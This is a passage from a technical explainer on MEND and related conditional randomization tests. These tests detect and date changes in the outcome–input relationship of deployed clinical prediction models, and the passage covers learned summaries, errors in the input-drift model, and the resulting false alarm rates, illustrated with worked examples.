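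Nie and Nicolae cite stock price volatility as a case where such changes matter. They developed a second statistic that compares whole distributions by measuring how similar pairs of outcomes are. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of records, while that of their statistic for averages grows with the square. An analyst could use the second statistic inside a CRT, but it would be simpler to apply MEND to squared prediction errors instead of outcomes. The problem does not arise with a yes-or-no outcome, because the risk determines the whole distribution.

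The test can also miss a change if the outcome model is too rigid. Suppose X has a standard normal distribution and the average outcome changes from 0 at every value of X to X² − 1. The best straight line through the data is flat at zero both before and after the change, so a linear regression on X has almost no chance of detecting it. Adding X² as an input, or using a model based on decision trees, would solve this.

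### How reliable is the estimated date?

The validity theorem covers only the p-value. A p-value of 0.01 is strong evidence that the relationship changed at some point, but it does not mean the estimated date is 99% certain. Huang and colleagues provide no confidence interval for the date.

A wrong outcome model, which does no harm to the p-value's validity, can make the date wrong. Suppose the share of patients with X = 1 jumps from 20% to 80% after period 1 and stays there, while the risks change after period 3 as before. An analyst uses a crude outcome model that ignores X and predicts the overall illness rate, which is 18%, 42%, 42% and 57% in the four periods. Leaving out sampling error again, the results are:

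| Candidate change point | D(τ) on the real data | D(τ) on redrawn data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After period 1 | 0.084 | 0.079 | 0.005 |
| After period 2 | 0.038 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| After period 3 | 0.053 | 0.009 | 0.044 |

Given enough records, the test correctly rejects H₀, because the real maximum of 0.084 exceeds the redrawn maximum of 0.079. But it dates the change to the end of period 1, when only the inputs changed. The analyst could correct the date by subtracting from each D(τ) its average over the real and redrawn data sets before taking the maximum. That would give the right date here, and the test would stay valid as long as the analyst treated the real and redrawn values alike. An outcome model that uses X would also give the right date.

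MEND's alternative hypothesis is that the relationship changes once, abruptly. If it changes gradually, H₀ is still false and the test can still detect the change, but there is no single date to find. Suppose the risk for patients with X = 1 rises steadily over four equal periods, from 0.50 to 0.56, 0.62 and 0.68. The average risk after each of the three candidate dates exceeds the average before it by 0.12. The same tie occurs with any number of equal periods. Sampling error then determines the estimated date, which tends to be the first or last candidate because the error is largest there.

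Several changes can also cancel out. If the relationship changes for two months in the middle of a ten-month series and then reverts, the difference at the best candidate is only a third of the true difference, and D(τ) is a ninth of what a lasting change would give. Huang and colleagues leave multiple change points to future work. When they tried MEND on hospital records of emergency visits, they used only the months from April to December, partly to avoid having several changes in the data. A CRT could look for temporary changes by also comparing shorter periods, as long as the analyst repeated the whole search on every redraw.

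### Methods that give a guarantee for the date

Several recent methods produce a confidence set, a list of dates that contains the true one with a stated probability, such as 95%. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values*, test each candidate date separately. They score the records on each side of the date and rank the scores. If the date is the true change point, the records on each side are exchangeable and the ranks should show no pattern over time. The confidence set contains the dates the test does not reject. The guarantee holds for any sample size and requires no model of the distributions.

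If nothing changed, no date stands out and the set is very wide. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values*, calculated that the set contains on average about 189 of the 199 possible dates when there are 200 records. They also proved that when there is a change, the set shrinks relative to the length of the series as records accumulate.

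A newer method, from *Conformal changepoint localization* (Hore and Ramdas, 2026), shuffles the records within each side of a candidate date and checks whether the real order looks unusual. Hore and Ramdas tested it on 1,000 film reviews with a change after the 400th. When the reviews went from all positive to all negative, the 95% confidence set contained only positions 400 and 401. When the share of positive reviews fell from 60% to 40%, the set ran from 326 to 463. They also proved that every confidence set with this kind of guarantee is a special case of their method, and showed how to build a valid set around any estimated date. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) extends such guarantees to data that a team monitors continuously until an alarm, given that the alarm is correct.

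ART (Cui, Geng and colleagues, 2025) can detect several changes. It scores each record, for example by its squared error under one model fitted to all the data, and looks for stretches of time in which the ranks of the scores shift. With 95% probability, every stretch it reports contains at least one change.

These methods all look for changes in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. The conformal methods require the records on each side of the change to be exchangeable, which rules out input drift within either side. ART's null hypothesis is that all records have the same distribution, and its regression example assumes that the inputs do not drift. If only the mix of patients changed, any of these methods could correctly date that change, but a team does not need that date to refit its deployed model. If the patients grew steadily older, no single date would satisfy the conformal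 methods' assumptions, so their guarantee would not apply. Testing the deployed model's errors instead would not help, because input drift alone can change the error rate.

Some older methods target p(Y | X), but they assume a specific model. *Change point inference in high-dimensional regression models under temporal dependence* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives confidence intervals for the dates at which regression coefficients change. These intervals are valid only in large samples. The error in the date scales with the inverse square of the size of the change, so halving the change makes the interval about four times as wide.

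A CRT can also test each date separately, although Huang and colleagues do not do this. For a candidate τ, the null hypothesis is that p(Y | X) is constant up to τ and constant again afterwards. The analyst uses the drift model to redraw the period labels of early records among the early periods only, and those of late records among the late periods only. If τ is the true change point, the redrawn labels are exchangeable with the real ones, so a test at the 5% level keeps τ with at least 95% probability. The dates it keeps form a 95% confidence set for the date of a change in p(Y | X), whether or not the inputs drift. In the four-period case, candidates 1 and 2 would each leave the real change inside the later group, and with enough records the test would reject them. If the test rejects every candidate, the likely explanations are a gradual change, several changes or an inaccurate drift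 model.

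## Does validity survive when refitting is replaced by a learned summary?

With T periods and K redraws, MEND takes 2 × (T − 1) × (K + 1) model fits, or 18,000 in the earlier case of ten periods and 999 redraws. If each fit takes a minute, one test takes twelve and a half days. Several methods fit the large model only once, or a few times, and repeat a much faster calculation for each redraw. This shortcut keeps the test valid as long as the large model doesn't learn from the real time labels of the records being tested.

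### Fitting on separate records

Tansey, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *The Holdout Randomization Test*, proposed a test for which variables matter in a black-box predictive model. The analyst fits the model once on part of the data and measures its error on the rest. To test one variable, the analyst repeatedly redraws its values in the held-out records and measures the error of the same fitted model each time. If the real values give a lower error than nearly all the redrawn ones, the variable carries information about the outcome that the other variables lack. The p-value is valid for any predictive model.

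The same idea works for time labels. With ten periods, the analyst uses half the records, with their real labels, to fit a "before" and an "after" model for each of the nine candidate dates, or 18 models in all. The analyst then computes how likely each outcome in the other half is under each model. For a given candidate, the "before" model applies to records labelled up to that date and the "after" model to the rest, and S is the highest total log-likelihood over the nine candidates. Redrawing the labels only changes which of the two models applies to a record, so no model needs refitting.

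This saves computing time but reduces power. By the formula of Katsevich and Ramdas, halving the number of records in the test lowers power from 80% to about 55%. The outcome models also get worse because they learn from only half the records. With 100 labelled records per period, the model for the last period would have 50. The analyst can recover some of the loss by swapping the two halves to get a second p-value and rejecting H₀ if either p-value is at or below 2.5%.

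### Reducing the inputs to a few numbers

The analyst doesn't have to split the records if the large model is fitted without the time labels. *Fast and Powerful Conditional Randomization Testing via Distillation* (Liu, Katsevich and colleagues, 2020) introduced the distilled CRT, which computes two low-dimensional summaries of the inputs before any redrawing. In monitoring, the first summary, d_Y(X), predicts the outcome from the inputs. It could be the output of a neural network fitted to the inputs and outcomes from all periods together. The second, d_R(X), predicts the time label from the inputs, and could be the drift model's probability that a record comes from the second of two periods. The analyst then redraws the labels from p(R | X) as usual, but computes the statistic from only the outcomes, the labels and the two summaries.

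With two periods numbered 0 and 1, a simple choice is

S = | Σᵢ (Yᵢ − d_Y(Xᵢ)) × (Rᵢ − d_R(Xᵢ)) |

This statistic is large if outcomes in the second period tend to be higher or lower than expected from the inputs. Each redraw takes one multiplication per record.

However, the summaries can leave out what changed. In the worked example's outcome change, a model fitted without time labels predicts the average risks over the two periods, 0.075 for X = 0 and 0.60 for X = 1. In the second period, patients with X = 0 fall ill less often than predicted and patients with X = 1 more often. With an 80:20 mix of the two groups, these deviations cancel in the sum, so the statistic above has no power. An easy fix is to let the effect of the period depend on d_Y, which differs between the two groups.

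Other cases have no such fix. Suppose X is standard normal in both periods, and the average outcome is X in the first period and −X in the second. With equal numbers of records, a model fitted without time labels predicts 0 for everyone. The summary d_R is also the same for everyone, because the inputs don't drift. The summaries contain no information about X, and the outcomes have the same overall distribution in both periods, so no statistic built from these quantities can detect the change.

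### A mixture model fitted without time labels

In this example, the records still contain traces of the change even without their time labels. Among cases with X near 2, the outcomes cluster around 2 and −2 instead of around a single value. Huang and colleagues designed a faster version of MEND, called MEND-LAD, to use such traces. The letters stand for "latent mixture model distillation". The method assumes that every outcome comes from one of two relationships, without specifying which:

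p(Y | X) = π₀ × p₀(Y | X) + π₁ × p₁(Y | X)

If there is a change point, p₀ and p₁ should correspond to the relationships before and after it, and π₀ and π₁ to the shares of records on either side.

The analyst fits the mixture with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which starts from a rough guess at both relationships and then alternates between two steps:

1. For each record, compute the probability that its outcome came from p₀, given the current estimates.
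2. Refit both relationships, using these probabilities as weights, and set π₀ to their average.

Suppose the outcome is length of stay, and for one patient the current estimate of p₀ predicts 4 days and that of the second relationship predicts 7, each with a standard deviation of 1 day, and π₀ = 0.7. If the patient stayed 5 days, the probability that the record belongs to p₀ is 0.91. The record gets weight 0.91 in refitting the first relationship and 0.09 in refitting the second. The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

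The result is a pair of predictions for each record, m₀(X) and m₁(X), which replace the full set of inputs in the statistic. For each candidate date τ, the analyst finds the mixing weight a that best fits

Y ≈ a × m₀(X) + (1 − a) × m₁(X)

by least squares, once for the records up to τ and once for the later ones. The statistic S is the largest value of |a_before − a_after| over all candidates. The absolute value matters because the mixture has no way of telling which relationship came first. A small penalty pulls a towards 0.5, so that the calculation doesn't break down when the two predictions are nearly identical.

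For example, suppose there are ten equal periods with stable inputs, the relationship changes after the seventh, and the mixture has recovered both relationships exactly. At the true date, a is 1 before and 0 after, so the difference is 1. If the candidate is the end of period 5, the later records include two periods from before the change and three from after it, so a_after is 0.4 and the difference is 0.6. If the candidate is the end of period 9, the difference is 0.78. After a redraw, a is about 0.7 on both sides of every candidate, and any difference is due to sampling error.

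The analyst uses the same mixture for every candidate date and redraw. The analyst still computes 18,000 mixing weights, but each comes from a formula with two sums. In Huang and colleagues' high-dimensional simulations, this approach cut the average run time from 19 minutes to half a minute.

| Method, with ten periods and 999 redraws | Fits of a large model | Use of time labels in these fits |
|---|---|---|
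| MEND | 18,000 | Real or redrawn labels, refitted every time |
| Holdout randomization test, adapted to dates | 18 | Real labels, but only of records outside the test |
| Distilled CRT | 1 outcome model | None |
| MEND-LAD | 1 mixture, with several rounds of EM | None |

A second version of MEND-LAD, which Huang and colleagues label "repr" for "representation", keeps more information about the inputs by adding those with the largest coefficients in either relationship to m₀(X) and m₁(X). The analyst then fits a small regression on all of these before and after each candidate date. This version is meant for cases where the two relationships have the wrong form, or where there are several change points and two relationships are not enough. The summary can also be the last hidden layer of a neural network trained to predict Y from X. A January 2026 revision of the paper covers a general distillation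 function and neural networks.

### Which summaries keep the test valid

A summary may depend in any way on the inputs and outcomes of the tested records, but not on their actual time labels. The analyst may use time labels only if the summary is refitted on every redraw or learned from separate records.

Let A be the procedure that learns the summary, so that d = A(X, Y), where X and Y are the inputs and outcomes of all the tested records. Holding X and Y fixed also fixes d, so the statistic S(Y, d(X), R) depends only on the labels R, and it is the same function for the real labels as for the redrawn ones. If H₀ is true and the drift model is correct, the real and redrawn lists of labels are exchangeable given X and Y. Applying the same function to each list gives exchangeable values of S, so the p-value is valid.

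If the summary is learned from separate, independent records, d is also fixed once those records are fixed, so the same argument applies. It also holds for a neural network with random starting weights, as long as the analyst draws the weights without regard to the labels and uses the same trained network for all redraws.

If the summary depends on the real labels R, the proof fails. The real statistic is S(Y, A(X, Y, R), R), which uses R twice. Without refitting, the redrawn statistic is S(Y, A(X, Y, R), R′), where the summary still uses the real labels but the rest of the calculation uses the redrawn labels R′. The two statistics are then no longer the same function of a single list of labels. Refitting on each redraw gives S(Y, A(X, Y, R′), R′), which restores the match.

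Time labels can also affect training in less obvious ways. Teams often store records in date order, and a network trained on them without shuffling tends to fit the latest ones best. An analyst might also give recent records more weight, or stop training when the error on the last month's records is lowest. Each makes the summary depend on the real labels, even though R is not an input to the network.

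The summary can replace the inputs only in the statistic, because the drift model still needs all the inputs. Under H₀, the outcome is independent of the period given X, but not necessarily given d(X). If d(X) is the same for everyone, redrawing the period labels from p(R | d(X)) amounts to an ordinary permutation test, which gave a false alarm about 98% of the time under the worked example's input drift.

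### How real labels in the summary cause false alarms

Suppose a hospital has ten types of patient, with 20 of each type in each of two periods, so the inputs don't drift. Every patient has a 50% risk of illness, so H₀ is true. The analyst wants a summary that shows where the relationship changed, so they score each patient by the second-period illness rate for their type minus the first-period rate. The statistic is the average, over the ten types, of the score times the difference in illness rates between the periods. It is large if the illness rate rose where the score is positive and fell where it is negative.

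Each difference in rates is pure noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. On the real labels, the score and the difference are equal, so S is an average of squares, with an expected value of about 0.025. On redrawn labels, the score is still the old difference, but the new difference is unrelated to it. Their products are as often negative as positive, so S centres on 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.008. Even though nothing has changed, the real value of S is typically three standard deviations above the mean of the redrawn values.

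The false alarm rate rises quickly with the number of types, because each one gives the score another accidental difference to match:

| Types of patient | False alarm rate of a test at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 99% |

More patients of each type would not help, because as the noise in the rates shrank, the real and redrawn values of S would shrink in proportion. A neural network with thousands of parameters can fit chance patterns far more closely than a table of ten numbers can.

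The rule allows three repairs, each of which brings the false alarm rate back to 5%. The analyst can recompute the scores on every redraw, so that each redrawn S is also an average of squares. They can also take the scores from separate patients, so that the real S centres on 0 like the redrawn ones, or use a score computed without the period labels, such as each type's illness rate over both periods.

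### What a poor summary costs

A summary that follows the rule keeps the test valid but can leave it unable to detect a change. If the EM algorithm returns the same relationship twice, m₀ and m₁ are equal and the penalty sets every mixing weight to 0.5. S is then 0 on the real data and on every redraw, so the p-value is 1.

The mixture can also converge on a real division unrelated to time. If planned and emergency admissions have very different lengths of stay and the inputs don't record the admission type, the best-fitting mixture may separate those two groups. As long as the share of emergency admissions among patients with the same inputs is the same in every period, the mixing weight stays constant and the test could miss a smaller change elsewhere. If that share rose, the weight would shift, and rejection would be correct because p(Y | X, R) would have changed.

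Small changes are hard to detect with a mixture. Two equally common groups of outcomes with normally distributed noise form separate peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. When the averages are closer, detection depends on subtler features, such as outcomes being more spread out for some inputs than for others. MEND can detect smaller changes by using the labels to sort the records, if there are enough records on each side.

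Yes-or-no outcomes make the two relationships even harder to separate. If a patient's risk is 0.2 under one relationship and 0.6 under the other, and both are equally likely, the outcome has probability 0.4, and a single relationship with a risk of 0.4 fits the data equally well. The mixture can separate the two only by assuming a form for them, for example that each is a logistic curve, since an average of two logistic curves is generally not logistic. That assumption is a weak basis for telling them apart. The hospital records of Huang and colleagues had a yes-or-no outcome, whether an emergency visit led to admission. In such cases the "repr" version is a sensible precaution, because the selected inputs can reveal a change even if the mixture fails.

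A neural network summary can hide a change by overfitting. If a large network memorizes the outcomes of the records it was trained on, its summary of each record predicts the outcome almost perfectly, whatever the period. Regressions on the summary before and after any date then have nearly the same coefficients, and the test doesn't detect a change. The overfitting doesn't cause false alarms, because the network was trained without the time labels. The analyst can avoid the problem by dividing the records into random groups and computing each group's summaries with a network trained on the others. This still follows the rule, because neither the groups nor the networks depend on the time labels.

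### Reusing a model that has already been trained

A team that already has a good outcome model and prefers not to train another can use the conditional independence test in *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026), which works with any pretrained model. The test doesn't require splitting the records into training and test sets, which would reduce power. It also requires less knowledge of the inputs than a CRT. For continuous variables, the analyst has to estimate only conditional expectations, not whole distributions.

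In monitoring, the pretrained model could be an outcome model fitted once to all the records, with the time label as an extra input. Using it in an ordinary CRT would break the rule. Reyero Lobo and colleagues support their method with a result on the stability of regularized models (models with a penalty on complexity) when one training variable is irrelevant. Intuitively, if the time label adds no information about the outcome, including it in training should hardly alter the model.

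This reasoning doesn't make an ordinary CRT valid. In the example with ten types of patient, a penalty that halved every score would halve both the real and redrawn values of S, leaving the false alarm rate at 99%. The guarantee therefore holds only for the full Semi-knockoffs procedure, which was designed for selecting variables, not for monitoring. The weaker requirement on the inputs may not help much with time labels either. With two periods, the expectation of R given X is the probability of the second period given X, so knowing it is the same as knowing the full drift model.

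A simpler option is to use the deployed model's prediction as the summary. If the team trained the model before the first monitored period, this summary was learned from separate records. The analyst can then regress the outcome on the prediction before and after each candidate date, without fitting a large model. This detects changes in how predicted risks relate to actual outcomes, but it misses changes that cancel out among cases with the same prediction.

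The analyst should check which version of the deployed model produced the predictions. Suppose the team retrained it on the records from periods 1 to 3, then used the new version to score all ten periods. The retrained model would fit the outcomes of the first three periods unusually well, partly by matching their noise. Redrawing the period labels would spread those records across other periods, so the good fit would stand out only under the real labels. The test could then report a change after period 3 even if only the retraining happened at that date.

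## How much does an error in the model of input drift cost?

The test is valid if the analyst redraws time labels from the true p(R | X), but monitoring teams usually have to estimate it from unlabelled records, which have inputs and a date but no outcome yet. An error in the estimate can cause false alarms, and how many depends on the size of the error, the number of records in the test and, above all, the test statistic.

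### The worst case

Berrett and colleagues proved that when H₀ is true,

false alarm rate ≤ α + average total variation distance between the true and assumed distributions of the time labels

The total variation distance applies to the whole list of n time labels jointly, given the inputs. If the real labels were one more draw from the analyst's drift model, all K + 1 lists would be exchangeable, and the test would reject with probability at most α. Using the labels' true distribution instead changes the probability of any event, including rejection, by at most the total variation distance, so the test rejects with probability at most α plus that distance. The argument requires the analyst to choose the drift model and the statistic without looking at the tested labels or outcomes.

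No better bound can hold for every statistic. Berrett and colleagues showed that for some statistic and some level α, the excess false alarm rate equals the distance, apart from a term that vanishes as the number of redraws grows. One such statistic is the probability of the labels under the true drift model divided by their probability under the assumed one. This ratio does not depend on the outcomes, so it can detect only that the drift model is wrong.

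A team usually fixes α at 5%, rather than choosing the level that would most favor an adversary. Zhong, Kuffner and Lahiri (2021), in *Conditional Randomization Rank Test*, studied a generalization of the CRT and proved that the worst-case excess at a fixed level is still at least proportional to the distance. For a small error and a 5% level, the worst statistic raises the false alarm rate by about a quarter of the distance.

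### Why more records make it worse

Under the input drift in the worked example, a patient with X = 0 has a probability of 0.2 of coming from the second period, and a patient with X = 1 has a probability of 0.8. Suppose the drift model's estimates are 0.25 and 0.75. Errors of this size are ordinary, since estimating each probability from 100 unlabelled records gives a standard error of 0.04.

A time label is unusual here if it puts a patient with X = 0 in the second period or one with X = 1 in the first. Real labels are unusual 20% of the time and redrawn labels 25% of the time, so the total variation distance between their distributions is 0.05 for a single record. But with 200 records, about 40 real labels and 50 redrawn labels are unusual, each count has a standard deviation of about 6, and the distance is 0.60. With 2,000 records, the counts are about 400 and 500, with standard deviations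 of about 19, so the two lists of labels are almost always distinguishable and the distance is 0.99.

The same thing happens to the difference in illness rates between the periods. With 200 records, the real difference still centres on 0.24. In the redraws, the expected number of ill patients is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 50 = 40 in the second period, which leaves 20 in the first, so the redrawn differences centre on 0.20. Their standard deviation is 0.056, and a one-sided 5% test rejects above 0.20 + 1.645 × 0.056 = 0.292. The real difference has a standard deviation of 0.052 and exceeds this threshold about 16% of the time, which is the false alarm rate. With 2,000 records, both standard deviations are about a third as large, but the centres are still 0.04 apart. The threshold falls to 0.229, below the real centre, and the false alarm rate rises to about 75%.

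An error in the drift model matters much less if the statistic adjusts for X. Suppose the analyst compares illness rates between the periods separately for X = 0 and X = 1, then averages the two differences. Under H₀ this average centres on 0 for both the real and the redrawn labels, whatever probabilities the drift model uses. The wrong drift model only makes the redrawn averages vary slightly less than they should.

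| Records with outcomes | Distance between real and redrawn labels | False alarms, worst statistic | False alarms, difference in illness rates | False alarms, average difference within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.60 | 47% | 16% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 98% | 48% | 6% |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | nearly 100% | 75% | 6% |

These rates are for one-sided tests at the 5% level and use a normal approximation. A wrong outcome model does no harm if the drift model is right, and a good outcome model prevents most of the harm from a wrong drift model.

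If the drift model understates the drift, with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, the redraws account for only part of the drift's effect and the test counts the rest as outcome change. The ordinary permutation test counts the whole effect as outcome change. If the model overstates the drift, with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.85, the redrawn differences centre on 0.28 and the one-sided test with 200 records gives false alarms only about 1% of the time, but it is also worse at detecting a real increase in risk. Analysts often penalize large coefficients to keep a drift model from overfitting, which pulls its probabilities towards each period's overall share. This tends to understate drift, which is the more dangerous error here.

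### How many unlabelled records would the bound require?

Total variation distance is awkward to add up over records, so Berrett and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true and assumed probabilities. The divergence for the whole list of labels is the sum of the divergences for the individual records. Pinsker's inequality then turns it into a bound on the distance:

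distance ≤ √(total divergence / 2)

Suppose the drift model has the right form, and the analyst estimates its d parameters by maximum likelihood from N unlabelled records. By standard large-sample theory, the fitted model's average divergence from the truth is about d/(2N) per record. Over n records with outcomes, the divergence totals about nd/(2N), so the distance is at most about √(nd/(4N)). Berrett and colleagues conclude that the distance becomes negligible when N is much larger than nd.

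Simulations by Huang and colleagues show how demanding this is. They estimated p(R | X) by logistic regression, in one case with ten periods and 20 inputs. With one period as the baseline, this model has an intercept and 20 coefficients for each of the other nine, or 189 parameters in total. They had n = 1,000 records with outcomes and N = 1,000 without. The total divergence is then about 94.5, and Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 6.9 on the total variation distance, which is uninformative because that distance can never exceed 1.

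| Unlabelled records | Total divergence | Pinsker's bound on the distance | False alarms at the 5% level, worst statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 94.5 | 6.9 (no information) | nearly 100% |
| 189,000 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 26% |
| 1.9 million | 0.05 | 0.16 | 9% |
| 19 million | 0.005 | 0.05 | 6% |

To keep the bound on excess false alarms to 0.05 in a test on 1,000 outcomes, the team would need about 19 million unlabelled records. The last column uses a normal approximation instead of Pinsker's inequality, which lowers the requirement, but the team would still need more than a million.

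Collecting more data of both kinds does not help if the two grow in proportion, because nd/(2N) then stays the same. Zhang, Chen and Leng (2026), in *CRT*, cite an earlier result that the expected distance may not vanish even as the sample size goes to infinity. More flexible drift models need even more unlabelled data. For a model that assumes only a smooth relationship between inputs and period, Berrett and colleagues put the squared error at about N⁻ᵃ, where a is small and depends on the number of inputs. If a were 1/2, N would have to be much larger than n², so 1,000 outcomes would require well over a million unlabelled records.

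### Why simulated tests do better than the bound

With 1,000 unlabelled records, where the bound is uninformative, Huang and colleagues measured false alarm rates of 4.1% for MEND and 4.4% for MEND-LAD at the 5% level. Berrett and colleagues tested 50 records with 20 conditioning variables and found false alarm rates very close to the nominal level once there were more than 50 unlabelled records. With 100 unlabelled records, Pinsker's bound for that experiment is about 1.6, which is also uninformative because it exceeds 1.

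These results are consistent with the bound, which has to cover the statistic most sensitive to errors in the drift model. A drift model with 189 parameters can have errors in all of them at once. The most sensitive statistic is affected by all of these errors together, while a statistic that an analyst would choose is affected by few of them.

A simple case makes this precise. Take two periods and a statistic that adds up one contribution for each record labelled "after". Suppose the drift model has the right form and the analyst fits it on separate records. In large samples, the estimation error increases the variance of the real statistic around the centre of the redraws by a factor of

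1 + q × n/N

where q is the share of the variation in the contributions that the drift model's inputs account for. The number of parameters has dropped out. For the difference in illness rates in the worked example, q is about 0.19. If the analyst has as many unlabelled records as labelled ones, the false alarm rate of a one-sided 5% test is about 6.6%, and even with q = 1 it would be about 12%. In the experiment of Berrett and colleagues, the conditioning variables explained only about 5% of the variance of the outcome, so q was small and there was little room for inflation.

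The outcome model can reduce q further by removing the part of the outcome that the inputs predict. In the simulation that gave 4.1% and 4.4%, the outcome was linear in the inputs, and MEND's lasso regressions had the right form to adjust for it. Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*, also consider the total variation bounds too pessimistic in practice. For a statistic based on a model's prediction error, they derive a bound that depends on the product of two errors. The first is the error in the model that plays the drift model's role, and the second measures how much the outcome model still depends on a variable that is irrelevant under H₀. Their result is for tests that accumulate evidence record by record, but the same reasoning applies here. Li and Liu (2023), in *Maxway CRT*, observe that the CRT does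 not have this double protection by default, and modify the redraws to provide it.

The 6.6% false alarm rate is an average over all the drift models a team might have fitted. A team has only one, and if it uses that model for every monthly test, it repeats the same error every month. If its estimate is unlucky, it could get false alarms in far more than 6.6% of its tests.

Some analysts have no separate unlabelled records, so they fit the drift model on the records they are testing. Berrett and colleagues' theory does not cover this, and in their simulations it made the test somewhat conservative at small sample sizes. This is probably because the fitted model follows chance patterns in the real labels, so the real statistic lies closer to the centre of the redraws than it should. In the worked example, the effect would lower the false alarm rate from 5% to about 3%.

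### Errors that more data will not fix

The reassuring results above cover only estimation error in a drift model of the right form. If the form is wrong, collecting more unlabelled records will not remove the resulting error, and its effect on the test grows with the number of outcomes, as it did between 200 and 2,000 records.

In *Pearson Chi-squared Conditional Randomization Test*, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021) show that a small error of this kind can cause far too many false rejections. For each record, their test draws artificial copies of the tested variable and ranks the real value among them. It then checks whether all ranks are equally common. In one simulation with 5,000 records, the tested variable had a normal distribution given the others, and the assumed standard deviation was 4% too large. At the 10% level, the test rejected a true H₀ in 59.5% of runs with one rejection threshold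 and in 18.6% with another. The paper attributes the higher rate to the stricter threshold, which must be a slip, because a stricter threshold cannot produce more rejections on the same data.

For one record, this error is a total variation distance of less than 0.03. The test is unusually sensitive to it because a wrong spread directly changes how often each rank occurs. An ordinary CRT based on a correlation would probably have been less affected. A time label has no standard deviation to misestimate, but a drift model can be overconfident or underconfident about the period, which has a similar effect.

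Unlabelled records can also come from the wrong population. Zhang and colleagues simulated a CRT whose unlabelled data followed a different relationship from the tested data, and two versions of the test gave false alarms 12.4% and 6.7% of the time at the 5% level. Berrett and colleagues note that the inputs can have a different distribution in the unlabelled records, as long as the conditional distribution that the test redraws from, which is p(R | X) in monitoring, is the same.

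Late outcomes easily break this condition. Suppose a hospital knows every outcome from the first period of the worked example but only a random half of those from the second. Among records with known outcomes, the probability of coming from the second period is then 0.11 for X = 0 and 0.67 for X = 1, instead of 0.2 and 0.8. The records without outcomes all come from the second period, so a drift model fitted only on them would be useless. The analyst should fit the model on all records, then multiply each period's probability by the share of its outcomes that are known and rescale the products to sum to 1. This works if the chance of knowing the outcome depends only on the period. If doctors follow up some patients sooner than others, the analyst has to model that as well.

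### When the inputs reveal the date

The calculations so far rely on overlap between the periods, and many inputs weaken that overlap. A record number, a software version, or the result of a laboratory test that the hospital introduced in June can identify the period outright.

If only records from June onwards contain a certain field, a correct drift model never moves a record across that boundary. Comparing the records before June with those from June onwards then gives the same result on the real data and on every redraw, so the test cannot detect a change that happened exactly at that point. This limitation matters because a new record system or treatment protocol may change both the inputs and their relationship to the outcome.

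Many small drifts can together have almost the same effect as a single field that reveals the period. Suppose there are 200 independent, normally distributed inputs, and the mean of each shifts by 0.2 standard deviations between two periods. Each input is only weakly related to the period, but together they identify it correctly 92% of the time. The average variance of the time label given the inputs, s² in the power formula of Katsevich and Ramdas, falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, so the test needs more than four times as many records to detect the same shift in outcomes.

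Weak overlap also makes errors in the drift model more harmful. Suppose the distilled CRT is used to compare two periods, and its outcome summary, d_Y, predicts the average outcome perfectly. If every case has a 50% chance of coming from the second period and the drift model estimates 47%, the false alarm rate of a 5% test hardly changes. If the true chance is 5% and the estimate is 2%, also an error of three percentage points, the rate is about 21%, even in large samples. This is because the variance of a label with probability p is p(1 − p), which is nearly the same at 0.50 and 0.47 but more than twice as large at 0.05 as at 0.02. In the second case, the redrawn statistics therefore vary much less than the real one, and even a perfect outcome model cannot correct for that. For the same reason, Berrett and colleagues assume that the probabilities of a two-valued variable stay away from 0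 and 1 when they derive their sample-size guidance for it.

An analyst can leave out an input that only records the date, such as a running record number, if it does not affect the outcome. Leaving out an input that does affect the outcome changes the null hypothesis, and drift in that input could then look like outcome change. The analyst can also test only cases for which the drift model is reliable. Berrett and colleagues did this in a study of bicycle hire in Washington, D.C., where they redrew each ride's duration given its route and time of day. They estimated the distribution from 149,912 rides in September and November 2011, and tested 7,346 rides from October after discarding those with too few similar rides to learn from. This screening keeps the test valid if it uses only the inputs, but the conclusion then applies only to the remaining cases.

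### What MEND's theorem covers

Huang and colleagues write in their abstract that their method keeps good validity "even with imperfect knowledge of the temporal covariate shift", which it learns from unlabelled data. Their theorem does not show this, because it covers only redraws from the true p(R | X), not from an estimate.

If the error in the drift model stays fixed, the false alarm rate can rise as the number of records grows. In the worked example it rose from 16% to 75%. The theorem's conclusion is a limit as the number of records grows, but this doesn't mean that small errors in the drift model stop mattering with enough data.

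The claim about imperfect knowledge therefore rests on simulations. The simulation that produced the rates of 4.1% and 4.4% used normally distributed inputs whose averages changed over time while their correlations stayed fixed. Logistic regression is the right form for p(R | X) with such inputs, so the simulation covers estimation error but not a misspecified drift model. Huang and colleagues also simulated outcomes for real hospital inputs and again found false alarm rates near 5%. This is better evidence, since logistic regression may not suit real inputs, but the inputs came from one hospital system and the simulated outcomes followed a simple logistic model.

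Berrett and colleagues' bound allows for an estimated drift model, and it applies to MEND because MEND is a CRT with a particular statistic. If the drift model has the right form and the team fits it on separate records, the false alarm rate approaches the stated level as N/(n × d) grows. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, that ratio was 1/189.

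## Which versions of the test tolerate a poor model of input drift?

Few monitoring teams have the millions of unlabelled records that the worst-case bound can require, so statisticians have looked for versions of the test that are less sensitive to errors in the drift model. Some versions cancel particular errors in that model. Others compensate for its errors with an outcome model, so a bad outcome model can cause false alarms again.

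### Shuffling the real labels

The conditional permutation test (CPT) of Berrett and colleagues replaces independent redraws with weighted shuffles of the real time labels. The weight of a shuffle is the product of the drift model's probabilities p(R | X) over all the records, given their new labels. There are far too many shuffles to list, so the algorithm builds each one from swaps:

1. Pair up the records at random.
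2. For each pair i and j, swap the two labels with odds of p(Rⱼ | Xᵢ) × p(Rᵢ | Xⱼ) to p(Rᵢ | Xᵢ) × p(Rⱼ | Xⱼ).
3. Repeat with new pairs. Berrett and colleagues used 50 rounds.

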